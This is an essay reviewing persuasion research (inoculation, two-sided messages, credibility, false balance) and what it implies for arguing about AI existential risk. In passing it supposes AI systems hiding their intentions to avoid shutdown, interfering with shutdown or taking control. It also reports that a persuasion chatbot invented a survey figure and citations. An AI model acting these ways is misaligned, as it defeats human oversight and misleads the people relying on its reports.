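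The experiment tested high school students in 1949, shortly before the world learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The students heard a recorded radio program arguing that the Soviet Union could not produce atomic bombs in large numbers for at least five years. One version gave only the arguments for this conclusion, and the other also covered the main arguments against it. A week later, half of each group heard a second broadcast that argued the opposite. The table shows the percentage of students whose estimates moved toward the first program's conclusion minus the percentage whose estimates moved away from it.

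| First program | No second broadcast | After the second broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 64 | 2 |
| Two-sided | 69 | 61 |

Without the second broadcast, the effects of the two versions differed by only 5 points. The second broadcast eliminated nearly all of the one-sided program's effect but reduced the two-sided program's by only 8 points. Lumsdaine and Janis thought that listeners to the two-sided program had already considered the opposing arguments when they reached their conclusion, and so had reason to discount those arguments when they heard them again. They described these listeners as "inoculated".

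A gap of 59 points is far larger than anything in the meta-analyses, and one experiment on one topic can't show that it is typical. The experiment also didn't compare a message that only mentioned the opposing arguments with one that rebutted them, so it shows the benefit of covering the other side but not how much of that benefit came from rebuttals.

### Refutation as a vaccine

William McGuire turned the medical comparison into a theory. He reasoned that people tend to avoid arguments against their beliefs, so a belief everyone shares is like a person raised in a germ-free room, who seems healthy but has no defenses. More arguments for the belief won't help much, because people think they are hearing the obvious. A weak dose of the opposing arguments, along with their refutation, should alert people that the belief is open to attack and help them prepare to defend it.

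To test this, McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, chose four pieces of health advice that almost all students accepted, such as seeing a doctor at least once a year. The participants were 168 psychology students at the University of Illinois. McGuire told them they were trying out a test of analytic thinking and asked them to underline the most important clause in each paragraph. This disguised the study's purpose and made them read carefully.

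Each message was about 600 words long. A supportive message gave two arguments for the belief. A refutational message stated two objections and answered them in detail. One version, for example, answered the objections that annual checkups would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialization among doctors. An attacking message then developed two objections at length, with what looked like factual evidence. Some students read the two objections they had just seen refuted, while others read new ones, such as that annual checkups would turn people into hypochondriacs.

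The students then rated their agreement with each belief on a scale from 1 to 15. The table gives the average ratings when the defense came before the attack. Every attack was "new" for students who had seen no refutation.

| Defense | No attack | Attack with the refuted objections | Attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments only | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
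| Refutation only | 12.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Refutation and supporting arguments | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

With no defense, an attack lowered agreement by 2.5 points. A refutation prevented almost all of this loss when the attack used the same objections, but none of it when the objections were new. Supporting arguments alone gave so little protection that McGuire could not rule out chance. Reading both kinds of defense prevented about half of the loss from new objections. McGuire argued that the refutation showed students their belief was vulnerable, which gave them a reason to take the supporting arguments seriously.

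Before an attack, supporting arguments raised agreement the most, by about a point, but they protected it the least once the attack came. Refutation did not raise agreement, but it protected it almost completely against the objections it covered. This pattern is partly an artifact of the design, because the beliefs started near the top of the scale, with little room to rise. Still, it shows that a message's immediate effect can be a poor predictor of how well a belief will withstand attack.

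McGuire also gave some students the defenses after the attack instead of before it. The order made almost no difference. Students who read an attack and then a refutation of the same objections scored 12.31, as high as those who read the refutation first. This is encouraging for writers with technical readers, many of whom heard the standard objections years ago.

Many people dispute AI risk, unlike the truisms McGuire used. McGuire's students also encountered the attack within the same two-hour session. The experiment protected beliefs whether or not they were correct. One of the four was that everyone should get a chest X-ray every year to detect tuberculosis, which doctors no longer advise for healthy people. A thoroughly inoculated student would have been slower to accept the good arguments against yearly X-rays.

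### Objections nobody mentioned, and how long protection lasts

McGuire's result for new objections would be a problem for writers if it held everywhere, because no essay can cover every objection. But McGuire noted that in earlier studies, refutation alone had given some protection against new objections, though less than against the refuted ones. Later research is more favorable. John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled 54 tests of inoculation in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (2010). Inoculated people resisted attacks better than people who had received no message, by an average of 0.43 standard deviations (an r of about 0.21), and better than people who had read only supporting arguments. Protection against new objections did not differ reliably from protection against refuted ones.

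The contrast with McGuire's experiment may come from the topics. Later researchers mostly studied contested issues, where people can often use what they already know to respond to a new objection, whereas McGuire's students had probably never needed to justify brushing their teeth. If this guess is right, an engineer who already knows a lot about AI systems should be able to extend a rebuttal to related objections, but could equally use that knowledge to find a flaw in the rebuttal.

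Part of the protection may come from a warning rather than from the rebuttal, because an inoculation message also tells people that someone will try to change their minds. Wood and Quinn's *Forewarned and Forearmed* describes an earlier meta-analysis by William Benoit in which people who had been warned were less persuaded by the message that followed, with an average effect of r = 0.18 across 12 studies. On topics that matter to them, people who expect an attack on their views start to think of counterarguments before they hear it. A writer could exploit this by telling readers that skeptics will soon try to reassure them, which might protect the belief without giving readers a better reason to hold it.

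Warnings can also work against the writer. An engineer who has read that AI companies exaggerate the danger to win publicity has been warned about essays on AI risk, and may start arguing against one as soon as they see the title. Skeptics can also inoculate people against specific arguments. If a well-known researcher has described the point about off switches and explained why it fails, people who read that explanation have the kind of defense McGuire found most effective against an essay that repeats the point. The writer would then need to answer the researcher's explanation.

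Both kinds of protection fade. Banas and Rains found that protection was about as strong after a moderate delay as immediately after the message, but seemed to weaken after about two weeks. *Psychological Booster Shots Targeting Memory Increase Long-Term Resistance Against Misinformation* (2025), by Rakoen Maertens, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues, reports five preregistered experiments with 11,759 people. Written and video inoculations could still protect people against misinformation after a month, while the benefits of games designed for the same purpose faded faster. Follow-up messages that reminded people of the inoculation slowed the decline. This suggests that people lose protection largely because they forget what they learned, rather than because they stop caring about the issue.

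Those experiments tested whether people could resist misleading material. No comparable study has followed people who read a balanced argument about an unresolved scientific dispute and then spent a month hearing from informed opponents. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to how long an engineer would remember an answer about off switches.

### When colleagues raise the objections again

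A machine learning researcher who mentions an essay on AI risk at lunch will probably hear from colleagues that current models are too unreliable to take over anything, or that anyone could pull the plug. Those colleagues may repeat the objections for years. A one-sided essay that persuaded the researcher at first could therefore have little effect left a few days later, as happened with the students who heard only one side about Soviet bombs before the second broadcast.

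McGuire found the strongest protection against the exact objections that the message had answered, so it makes sense to prepare readers for that conversation by first answering the objections their colleagues raise. His results with both kinds of defense suggest that a writer should not cut the positive case to make room for rebuttals, because readers need supporting arguments to draw on when a new objection comes up. Since protection seems to depend on memory, a short answer that an engineer can repeat at lunch may be more useful than a complete one that nobody can remember.

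A lunch conversation is harder than any of these experiments in one respect, because a colleague can reply to the refutation, while McGuire's attacking message was fixed. If the researcher says that a capable AI would hide its intentions before anyone tried to switch it off, the colleague might ask why a system trained to answer questions would have intentions to hide. The researcher then has to defend the rebuttal as well as the conclusion, and an essay that never mentioned the colleague's reply will be of limited help.

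## How admitting an objection affects trust and belief

A rebuttal gives readers an argument against the objection. Just admitting the objection might also help, by making readers trust the writer and so take the rest of the essay more seriously, even if the rebuttal is only moderately good.

For this to work, the admission has to raise the writer's credibility, and the extra credibility has to produce agreement. But readers also see the objection itself, and it may persuade them. The effect on agreement therefore has two parts:

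effect on agreement = (gain in credibility × effect of credibility on agreement) + direct effect of the objection

If the writer admits an objection but doesn't answer it, the objection itself will usually lower readers' belief in the case. The admission then increases agreement only if the added trust in the writer raises belief by more.

### Why an admission might earn trust

One explanation is attribution, psychologists' term for how people account for what a speaker says. A car dealer may praise a car because it is good or because the dealer wants to sell it. The wish to sell is enough to explain the praise, so a buyer learns little about the car from it. If the dealer adds that the car burns a lot of fuel, the wish to sell can't explain the remark. The buyer may conclude that the dealer is reporting facts, and believe the praise as well.

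According to the discounting hypothesis, people know that a disputed question has another side and expect a fair speaker to mention it. If the speaker doesn't, they discount the rest of the message. If they expected a partisan but hear someone fair, they trust the speaker more.

Both explanations predict that a known advocate, such as a career AI safety researcher, will gain credibility by admitting an objection. Under the attribution explanation, though, the admission has to go against the advocate's interests. Someone who shares Andrew Ng's suspicion of the AI industry's motives will treat an AI company's warning that its product could be dangerous as advertising, but might give the company more credit for conceding that its systems are still too unreliable to take over anything. Under the discounting hypothesis, the advocate gains credibility because readers expected little fairness, so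 the gain should shrink with each later essay as they come to expect more.

Both explanations also predict a larger gain with skeptics than with people who already agree. Skeptics think the objection is right, so they notice when it is missing and suspect bias. The explanations make different predictions about a writer who admits three objections but misses the one readers care about most. Attribution suggests that the writer still gets some credit for the three admitted objections, whereas under the discounting hypothesis the writer may do worse than someone who admitted nothing. The soldiers' low ratings of the two-sided program that left out Russia fit the discounting hypothesis better.

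A survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines gives it some further support. According to *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35% said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of this group felt that key information had been missing, such as harms and uncertainties. However, about 91% also blamed communication they couldn't understand, and people don't always know where their doubts came from.

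An advocate's personal stake in a topic can also affect credibility before they admit any objection. In *When research is me-search*, people rated how credible they expected the future findings of Dr. Lohr, a veganism researcher, to be. Some of them learned that the topic affected Lohr personally. On average this made no reliable difference, but it lowered Lohr's expected credibility among people with negative attitudes toward veganism (a standardized effect of −0.32) and raised it among people with positive attitudes (0.18). A safety researcher who writes for doubters probably starts at a similar disadvantage, though the experiment did not test whether admitting an objection would remove it.

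### When scientists admit limits

Evidence on whether admissions raise credibility is mixed. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 study by Steijaert, Schaap and van 't Riet that directly supports the attribution explanation. When scientists communicated uncertainty, people suspected them less of bias, trusted them more and were more willing to donate. Other studies it reviews found that scientists gained no credibility by disclosing the limits of their evidence. People also trusted claims less when the message labeled the research behind them as low quality.

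An experiment shows that expressing doubt can lower trust as well as agreement. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its web page on vaccines and autism. The old page stated the scientific consensus that there is no link, while the new one states that studies have not ruled one out. In *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), Robert Böhm and colleagues showed 2,989 American adults the old version, the new version, or neither. Those who read the new version judged vaccines to be riskier and were less willing to get vaccinated. They also trusted the CDC less, and the effects were similar whatever their politics, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*.

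The new page also accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link, and this accusation could account for some of the lost trust. But in the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, one of the researchers, draws the broader lesson that communicators should express uncertainty in proportion to the evidence. An essay on AI risk would go against this advice if it treated every objection as equally serious, including those its author considers confused.

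### More trust and less agreement

Studies of vaccines and nuclear power provide the clearest cases of trust and agreement moving in opposite directions. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), Petersen, Bor and colleagues reported experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Telling people about a vaccine's drawbacks made them less willing to accept it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase either acceptance or trust.

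Kerr and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments in Britain that compared persuasive texts from official sources with balanced versions, rewritten to inform readers rather than persuade them. The balanced texts gave benefits and drawbacks, stated how uncertain the figures were and how good the evidence was, and corrected likely misunderstandings.

The first experiment took place in April 2021, with adults aged 18 to 50 who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. The persuasive text, adapted from the National Health Service website, called the vaccines "safe and effective". The balanced text presented vaccination as the reader's own choice and reported the results of a typical trial, including how often side effects occurred. These two groups had 1,959 people in total.

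The second experiment, with 1,034 adults, was about building a new nuclear power plant. The persuasive text, based on government documents, listed reliable low-carbon power and 10,000 jobs as benefits. The balanced text kept these benefits but described the jobs figure as a low-quality estimate. It also said that nuclear power costs more than renewables and that safe operation and waste storage are difficult. Participants in both experiments rated from 1 to 7 how trustworthy they found the information and the people who produced it.

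| Average rating | Persuasive text | Balanced text |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines: information | 5.28 | 5.39 |
| Vaccines: producers | 5.16 | 5.28 |
| Nuclear power: information | 4.70 | 4.92 |
| Nuclear power: producers | 4.35 | 4.63 |

The differences for vaccines were small enough to be due to chance. Those for nuclear power were 0.17 and 0.20 standard deviations (r of about 0.09 and 0.10).

Prior opinion mattered more than these averages suggest. In both experiments, people who began skeptical trusted the balanced text and its producers more than the persuasive ones, while supporters trusted the two about equally. By a rough calculation from the nuclear results, someone one standard deviation more negative than average about nuclear power trusted the balanced text's producers 0.45 standard deviations more, compared with 0.05 for someone one standard deviation more positive than average. Both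 explanations predict this pattern, and it probably also accounts for the weak average result for vaccines, since most participants in that experiment already thought vaccines were safe and effective. The most enthusiastic of them, about 14% of the sample, trusted the persuasive text slightly more.

But people who read the persuasive text supported the nuclear plant more than those who read the balanced one, even though they trusted their text less. Kerr and colleagues found no sign that this difference depended on prior opinion, so the balanced text did not win over the skeptics whose trust it had gained. The two vaccine texts produced no detectable difference in willingness to be vaccinated.

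Xu and Petty's work suggests that people argue back less when someone has recognized their view. Kerr and colleagues asked participants how much they had criticized the message while reading it. In both experiments, skeptics who read the balanced text reported criticizing it less than those who read the persuasive text. In the nuclear experiment, this didn't make them more supportive, perhaps because the listed drawbacks gave them enough reasons to oppose the plant without needing to argue.

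The nuclear result is not a forecast of how readers would respond to a two-sided message about AI risk. The balanced text made five kinds of change at once and left nuclear power's real drawbacks unanswered, so it was closer to a nonrefutational message than a refutational one. Unlike a two-sided message, it also made no recommendation. Kerr and colleagues point out that a text could disclose everything and still recommend one option, but they did not test one. They also did not measure support for the plant before people read the texts, so the persuasive text may have raised support, the balanced one may have lowered it, or both.

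The difference between the two topics probably reflects what the texts disclosed. The balanced vaccine text added side effects but also favorable trial results, while the balanced nuclear text mostly added reasons to hesitate. Likewise, an essay on AI risk would probably weaken its case less by conceding that nobody can say when dangerous systems will arrive than by conceding that such systems may never want anything, because only the second concession removes much of the reason to expect danger.

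### What credibility is worth to someone with an opinion

Even a large gain in credibility may produce little agreement. *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) pooled experiments in which people read a message from either a credible or a noncredible source. It included only experiments that measured opinions at least twice after the message, which left 53 data sets and about 4,500 people for the main analysis. The table shows how much more persuasive the credible source was, in standard deviations.

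| Audience | Right after the message | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| No prior opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The source's credibility mattered most to people who had no opinion and knew little about the topic. Kumkale and colleagues think these people rely on the source because they have nothing better to judge by, while others can draw on what they already believe. Among people with an opinion, the difference between those with high and lower knowledge could be due to chance. The researchers inferred from the topic whether people had a prior opinion, rather than asking them. For example, they assumed that people had opinions about abortion but not about a fictitious product.

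Machine learning researchers who have thought about AI risk belong in the last row. We can estimate how many of them an admission could win over by assuming that the credible and noncredible sources differed by one standard deviation in how credible people found them. The average reader of the balanced nuclear text trusted its producers 0.20 standard deviations more, and 0.20 × 0.24 is about 0.05. If half of the readers would otherwise agree, about two more in every hundred would agree after the admission. For the skeptics, whose trust rose by 0.45, the figure is about five. The true numbers are probably lower, because experimenters usually choose sources that differ a great deal. Even five is well below the difference of 13 readers in every hundred between refutational and nonrefutational messages in O'Keefe's averages, so a writer should expect to gain more from answering an objection than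 from admitting it.

Kumkale and colleagues suggest two exceptions that could apply to technical readers. People who distrust their own opinion may give more weight to what they read, and people who want a group to accept them may adopt the views of its members. Whether a respected researcher seems fair might matter more to a graduate student who is unsure about AI risk than to a professor who settled the question years ago.

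The influence of credibility also faded. In one of the pooled experiments, which used a message about atomic submarines, the credible source's advantage fell from 0.83 to 0.17 standard deviations in four weeks. The extra trust an engineer feels while reading may therefore have little effect a month later, when colleagues bring up the off switch.

Admitting uncertainty may be more useful later, if events go against the writer. Stedtnitz and coauthors tested this with 2,165 people. They first gave participants projections of a vaccine's effectiveness and safety, with or without the range of uncertainty. They then reported new data that were worse than the original estimates but just inside that range. Stating the uncertainty did little harm at first and partly protected people's confidence after the new data. Similarly, a writer who gives a wide range of dates for dangerous AI, and explains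 why it is wide, has less to explain if the earliest dates pass and it has not arrived.

### False balance

Critics of the news media warn that giving one dissenter equal space when nearly all experts agree can make the experts look evenly divided, a problem called false balance. Readers may trust the writer more for presenting both sides and still draw the wrong conclusion about what experts think.

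Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave participants a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some participants also read comments from two experts who disagreed. The comments added nothing about how many experts were on each side, but participants who read them distinguished less clearly between issues with a strong consensus and issues without one when rating how far the experts agreed. They were about one-third less likely to believe there was a consensus, according to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*.

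Koehler measured people's beliefs about the experts, not about the issue. The experiment also presented the dissenter's view in a separate comment, while a refutational message may have one sentence on an objection and four on the answer. Readers of such a message would probably overestimate the dissent less, though none of these experiments tested that.

One possible remedy is for editors to state where most experts stand. The University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* calls this "weight of evidence" reporting and notes that the BBC has adopted it. Imundo and Rapp (2021) tested it in three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when it appeared alongside the consensus view, and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Participants gave the contrarians less weight when the researchers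 reminded them of the broader consensus, according to Northwestern University (2022).

This is consistent with Koehler, whose participants had the full count and were still misled, because a statement of the weight of evidence can reduce the harm without removing it. Koehler compared people who saw the count and the comments with people who saw only the count, and so measured the harm that remained when people could see the count. Imundo and Rapp measured how much a reminder helped people who had already read a contrarian.

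It may also fail if people don't take it in. Kause and Schmid (2025), in *Expert Consensus Messaging as a Lever Against Vaccination Misinformation*, showed 1,020 Germans an online debate about a vaccine for an invented disease. Some first read that experts agreed the vaccine was effective, some read rebuttals of the misinformation in the debate, some read both, and some read neither. Neither the consensus statement nor the rebuttals had the predicted effect on how convincing people found the misinformation or on their willingness to be vaccinated. The expected pattern appeared among participants who answered a check question correctly, but the researchers had not planned that analysis, and those participants may have differed from the others in ways besides attention.

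### The missing consensus on AI risk

A writer covering climate change can correct false balance by reporting that nearly all climate scientists agree. AI risk has no comparable consensus, and even Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree about it. An article that gave each side equal space might exaggerate the disagreement, understate it or get it about right, and nobody can tell which without agreeing on who counts as an expert. The answer could change depending on whether that means everyone who publishes on machine learning, only people who build the largest models, or only people who study how such models fail.

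It would also change with the question. Suppose that half of all experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and the other half put it at 20%. A worried writer could truthfully report that every expert sees some risk, and a skeptical writer that every expert thinks catastrophe is unlikely. Both statements sound like a consensus, even though the experts' estimates differ by a factor of twenty. Climate scientists can at least agree on a yes-or-no question, whether humans are causing the warming, but much of the dispute over AI risk is about how likely something is and how much attention it deserves.

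A writer can still follow Harpviken's advice and weigh individual claims by their evidence, without counting experts. Researchers can test whether a current model will interfere with an attempt to shut it down, and the writer can report how often it does. Nobody can test in the same way whether a far more capable system would take control of the future. The writer can give readers some sense of the weight of evidence, even when experts are split, by saying which claims rest on experiments and which on argument.

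Technical readers can also compare claims about expert opinion with what their own colleagues think. An engineer who works with skeptics may find "Many experts are worried" selective, even if it is accurate. The writer would then lose the credibility that admitting the objection was meant to gain.

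## Studies in which the public met AI risk arguments together with objections

Most of the evidence on two-sided messages comes from other subjects, such as the Pacific war, civil defense and nuclear power. In a few projects, researchers showed people arguments for AI existential risk together with objections, and asked for their opinions before and after. These projects range from a short online poll to an eight-week debate among paid forecasters. None randomly assigned people to a one-sided or a two-sided version, so they give only indirect evidence about which form works better.

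### Ten arguments and a control about music

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young collected arguments for AI risk on a wiki run by AI Impacts. They wondered whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to convince the public, so they ran a poll. The results confused them, and they eventually ran four polls, with about 570 people in total and 500 in the main one. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* calls the project small and scrappy, and warns that it involved no careful analysis or error checking. AI Impacts recruited the participants through Positly, an online service, and apparently required only that they be in America.

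Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if developed, would make humans extinct or leave them "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. Ten of the arguments were real. The eleventh, a control, was presented like the others as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

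The first poll listed objections under each argument. The wiki page *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* shows roughly what people saw, though the poll's wording may have differed. One argument on the page is that AI may help some people bring about the future they want, which could be a catastrophe by the values of everyone else. The page lists two objections to this. One is that human values might turn out to be reasonably similar. The other is that the argument applies to anything that gives people more power, so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous. The page doesn't answer either objection, so the combination is a nonrefutational message.

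### Twenty-one down, seven up

Far more people in the first poll lowered their estimates than raised them, though many of those who lowered them said they found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts eventually attributed this to the objections and removed them from the second and fourth polls, where estimates rose overall. The table compares people who saw objections with those in the main poll, who did not.

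| Poll | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With objections (40 people) | 17.5% | 30% | 52.5% |
| Without objections (about 500 people) | 20% | 65% | 15% |

The top row represents 7 people who went up, 12 who stayed and 21 who went down. A sign test shows whether chance could explain such a lopsided result. It ignores the 12 who stayed and treats each of the other 28 as a coin toss, equally likely to go up or down. The probability that 7 or fewer go up is the number of ways to choose at most 7 people out of 28, divided by the number of possible outcomes:

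1,683,218 ÷ 2²⁸ ≈ 0.0063

Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives about 0.0125, or 1 in 80, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The same test gives weaker evidence of an effect in the main poll. About 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 14. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3%. So the evidence that the arguments with objections lowered people's estimates is stronger than the evidence that the arguments alone raised them.

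Almost the same share of people raised their estimates with and without objections, but many more lowered them when they saw objections. The objections seem to have given a reason for doubt to people who would otherwise have kept their original answer.

The difference is also surprisingly large. If each person scores 1 for going up, 0 for staying and −1 for going down, the gap between the two polls corresponds to an effect size r of about −0.28. O'Keefe's average for messages with unanswered objections was −0.05, and −0.28 is at the bottom of the range in which O'Keefe and Hoeken would expect the next study to fall. Either objections weaken arguments about AI risk more than they weaken most other arguments, or something else differed between the polls.

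### What else could have lowered the estimates

The people who saw objections and those who did not took part in different polls, so they may have differed in other ways. AI Impacts also proposed its explanation after seeing the first results. In the explanation's favor, it implied that removing the objections would reverse the trend, and the trend did reverse in the second poll. The post does not describe what the third poll contained. If it included objections, the 40 people in the top row may come from two polls.

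The answer format also affected the results. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those who used the slider changed their estimates much more often, probably because it is hard to find the same spot twice. If the first poll relied more on sliders than the main one, that could explain why so few people kept their original answer. It would not explain why three-quarters of those who changed lowered their estimates, since the slider increased movement in both directions. People who used the buttons gave substantially lower estimates before reading anything, perhaps because the options "<1%" and "1–5%" made a low answer look normal.

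The control argument, a paragraph about AI and music, casts doubt on the whole measure. It ranked third worst of the eleven arguments at raising estimates, ahead of two real arguments for AI risk. People also rated it the third most compelling. They may have meant that AI will contribute to music, which is easy to believe and has no bearing on danger. But if a paragraph about music changes people's estimates about as much as an argument about extinction does, many of the changes in the main poll were probably noise.

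The argument from expert opinion did worst. It was that experts put substantial credence on human extinction, with 5% given as an example, but poll participants' estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. A reader of the post suggested that people had moved toward the experts' number, which for most of them meant moving down. A writer who cites a 5% risk to alarm people could likewise reduce concern in any audience that already expects a higher risk.

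Individual answers were often hard to interpret. One participant rated an argument's compellingness 4 out of 5, then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. AI Impacts had the impression that such contradictions were more common in the first poll than in the last, and wondered whether the objections were responsible. A participant could give these answers if they found the argument compelling but the objections more so.

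The objections may have been weak. A commenter on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* called them "consistently bad" and suspected that the writers hadn't been talking to good critics. The commenter proposed a stronger objection, that today's AI models already understand human motivations quite well because they learn from human writing, so it may not be so hard to give them goals compatible with human welfare. If weak objections lowered estimates this much, better ones might have lowered them further. The objections were probably also new to many people polled, which may have made them more damaging, as in Weston's experiment.

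### Adding a reply to each objection

The polls didn't test refutational messages, because they included no responses to the objections. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested following each objection with a response, hoping this would mostly cancel the effect of simply seeing an objection and leave the effect of the argument. The reader also admitted that adding responses might just "flip the sign again", with people agreeing with whichever side they had read last.

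The post reports no poll of this kind. A brief search in late 2026 also found none, and found no randomized experiment that varied the objections or rebuttals in a message about AI risk, though a more thorough search might find one.

The closest attempt is a chatbot that MikhailSamin (2025) announced on a forum for effective altruists in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*. Users type in their own reasons for thinking that AI will not kill everyone, and the chatbot answers them. Because it responds to objections people already have, it avoids teaching them new ones. After a message, the chatbot asks how helpful it was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The median of 24 ratings was 5 out of 10.

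Those ratings are very weak evidence, because there was no control group and the scale mixes helpfulness with persuasiveness. One person gave a zero because they were already convinced. People who bother to rate a chatbot may also be unusual, as MikhailSamin acknowledged. Another forum user found that the chatbot had cited a survey figure and a passage that did not exist in the paper it named, and that all of its links in their exchange were dead. MikhailSamin replied that the page has a warning about invented links and that most conversations deal with arguments rather than surveys. An engineer who checked one of those links would probably trust the rest of the rebuttal less.

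### The Harvard event

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, presented the book's case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections gathered from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One objection, similar to the AI Impacts commenter's stronger one, was that language models learn from human writing and so may interpret human goals and values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes. Because Soares had the chance to respond to every objection, the event was closer to a refutational message than the polls were.

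In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), the audience took an anonymous survey on their phones before and after the event. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to calculate averages. Among the 89 people whose two surveys they could match, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. In the second survey, 29 people chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

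After the event, the survey also asked how much people had previously heard or read about the arguments. The table has no separate row for one person who had heard nothing, but the bottom row includes them.

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Stayed | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
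| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The table shows that the newcomers at Harvard moved furthest toward the speaker's conclusion, although Weston's work and Hass and Linder's suggest that objections should weaken a message most for people who have not heard them before. These findings may be compatible. The newcomers were also hearing most of the arguments for the first time, so they had more to learn from both sides, and they might have moved even further after the talk alone. A survey between the talk and the conversation would have given some idea of whether they did, but nobody conducted one.

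The timing of the familiarity question may explain part of the pattern. Someone who learned a great deal during the evening could easily decide afterward that they had known only a little before it, while someone who heard nothing new would be more likely to remember being well informed. The top rows would then contain more of the people who changed their minds.

The self-described experts are the group most relevant to technical readers, but there is very little evidence about them. Two of the ten went down and none went up, but if two people change their minds at random, both will go down one time in four. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with questions such as the one about language models. If so, an objection raised on stage persuaded them more than the reply did. But the experts may simply have had firmer opinions. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential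 Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), short readings also had no clear effect on AI experts.

The survey can't show that the objections helped, because there was no one-sided event for comparison. The audience had also chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll with the same wording. Their typical estimate of the risk was about 50%, ten times the 5% median that AI researchers gave to a similar question that year. The survey therefore provides little evidence about skeptics, who are the main audience for a two-sided message.

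The average may also overstate the change. Of the 129 people who took the first survey, 40 never took the second. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, those who remained would look more persuaded than the audience as a whole. Those who stayed had just heard a speaker argue for a high number, and some may have raised their answers out of politeness, although the survey was anonymous. The two people on stage, Kestin and Soares, also wrote the paper.

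After more than half an hour of questions and objections, participants' average confidence in their estimates had risen from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Among those who had known only a little beforehand, it rose by 0.80 points. This result is useful for writers who worry that objections will leave people confused, though it does not show whether participants had good reason to be more confident.

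### When skeptics make their own case

Unlike Kestin, who raised objections on behalf of other people and had no stake in winning, the skeptics at the Munk Debate on AI on June 22, 2023 were committed to the views they argued. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the claim that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, another AI researcher, opposed it. Karl von Wendt (2023) reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement and a short turn to respond, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and then closing statements.

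Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports that the audience voted 67% to 33% for the claim before the debate and 64% to 36% afterward, a 3-point swing that gave the skeptics the win. The count is unreliable because the voting system failed at the end and the organizers collected the second vote by email. A video of the event at first showed 61% to 39%. Nobody outside the organization seems to know how many people replied or whether they were typical of the audience. Even if 1,000 different people had voted each time, chance would produce a swing of at least 3 points about one time in six.

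Before the debate, 92% of the audience said they might change their minds. Most evidently kept their original view, although the votes show only the net change, so more people may have switched in each direction.

The debate differs from a two-sided essay in ways that favor the objections. The skeptics had as much time as the other side, chose their own best points and could reply to every rebuttal. They also disagreed with each other, so a rebuttal that worked against one would not have worked against the other. In von Wendt's summary, LeCun accepted that AI more capable than humans is possible but said people would keep it under control, while Mitchell expected AI to remain less capable than humans for a long time.

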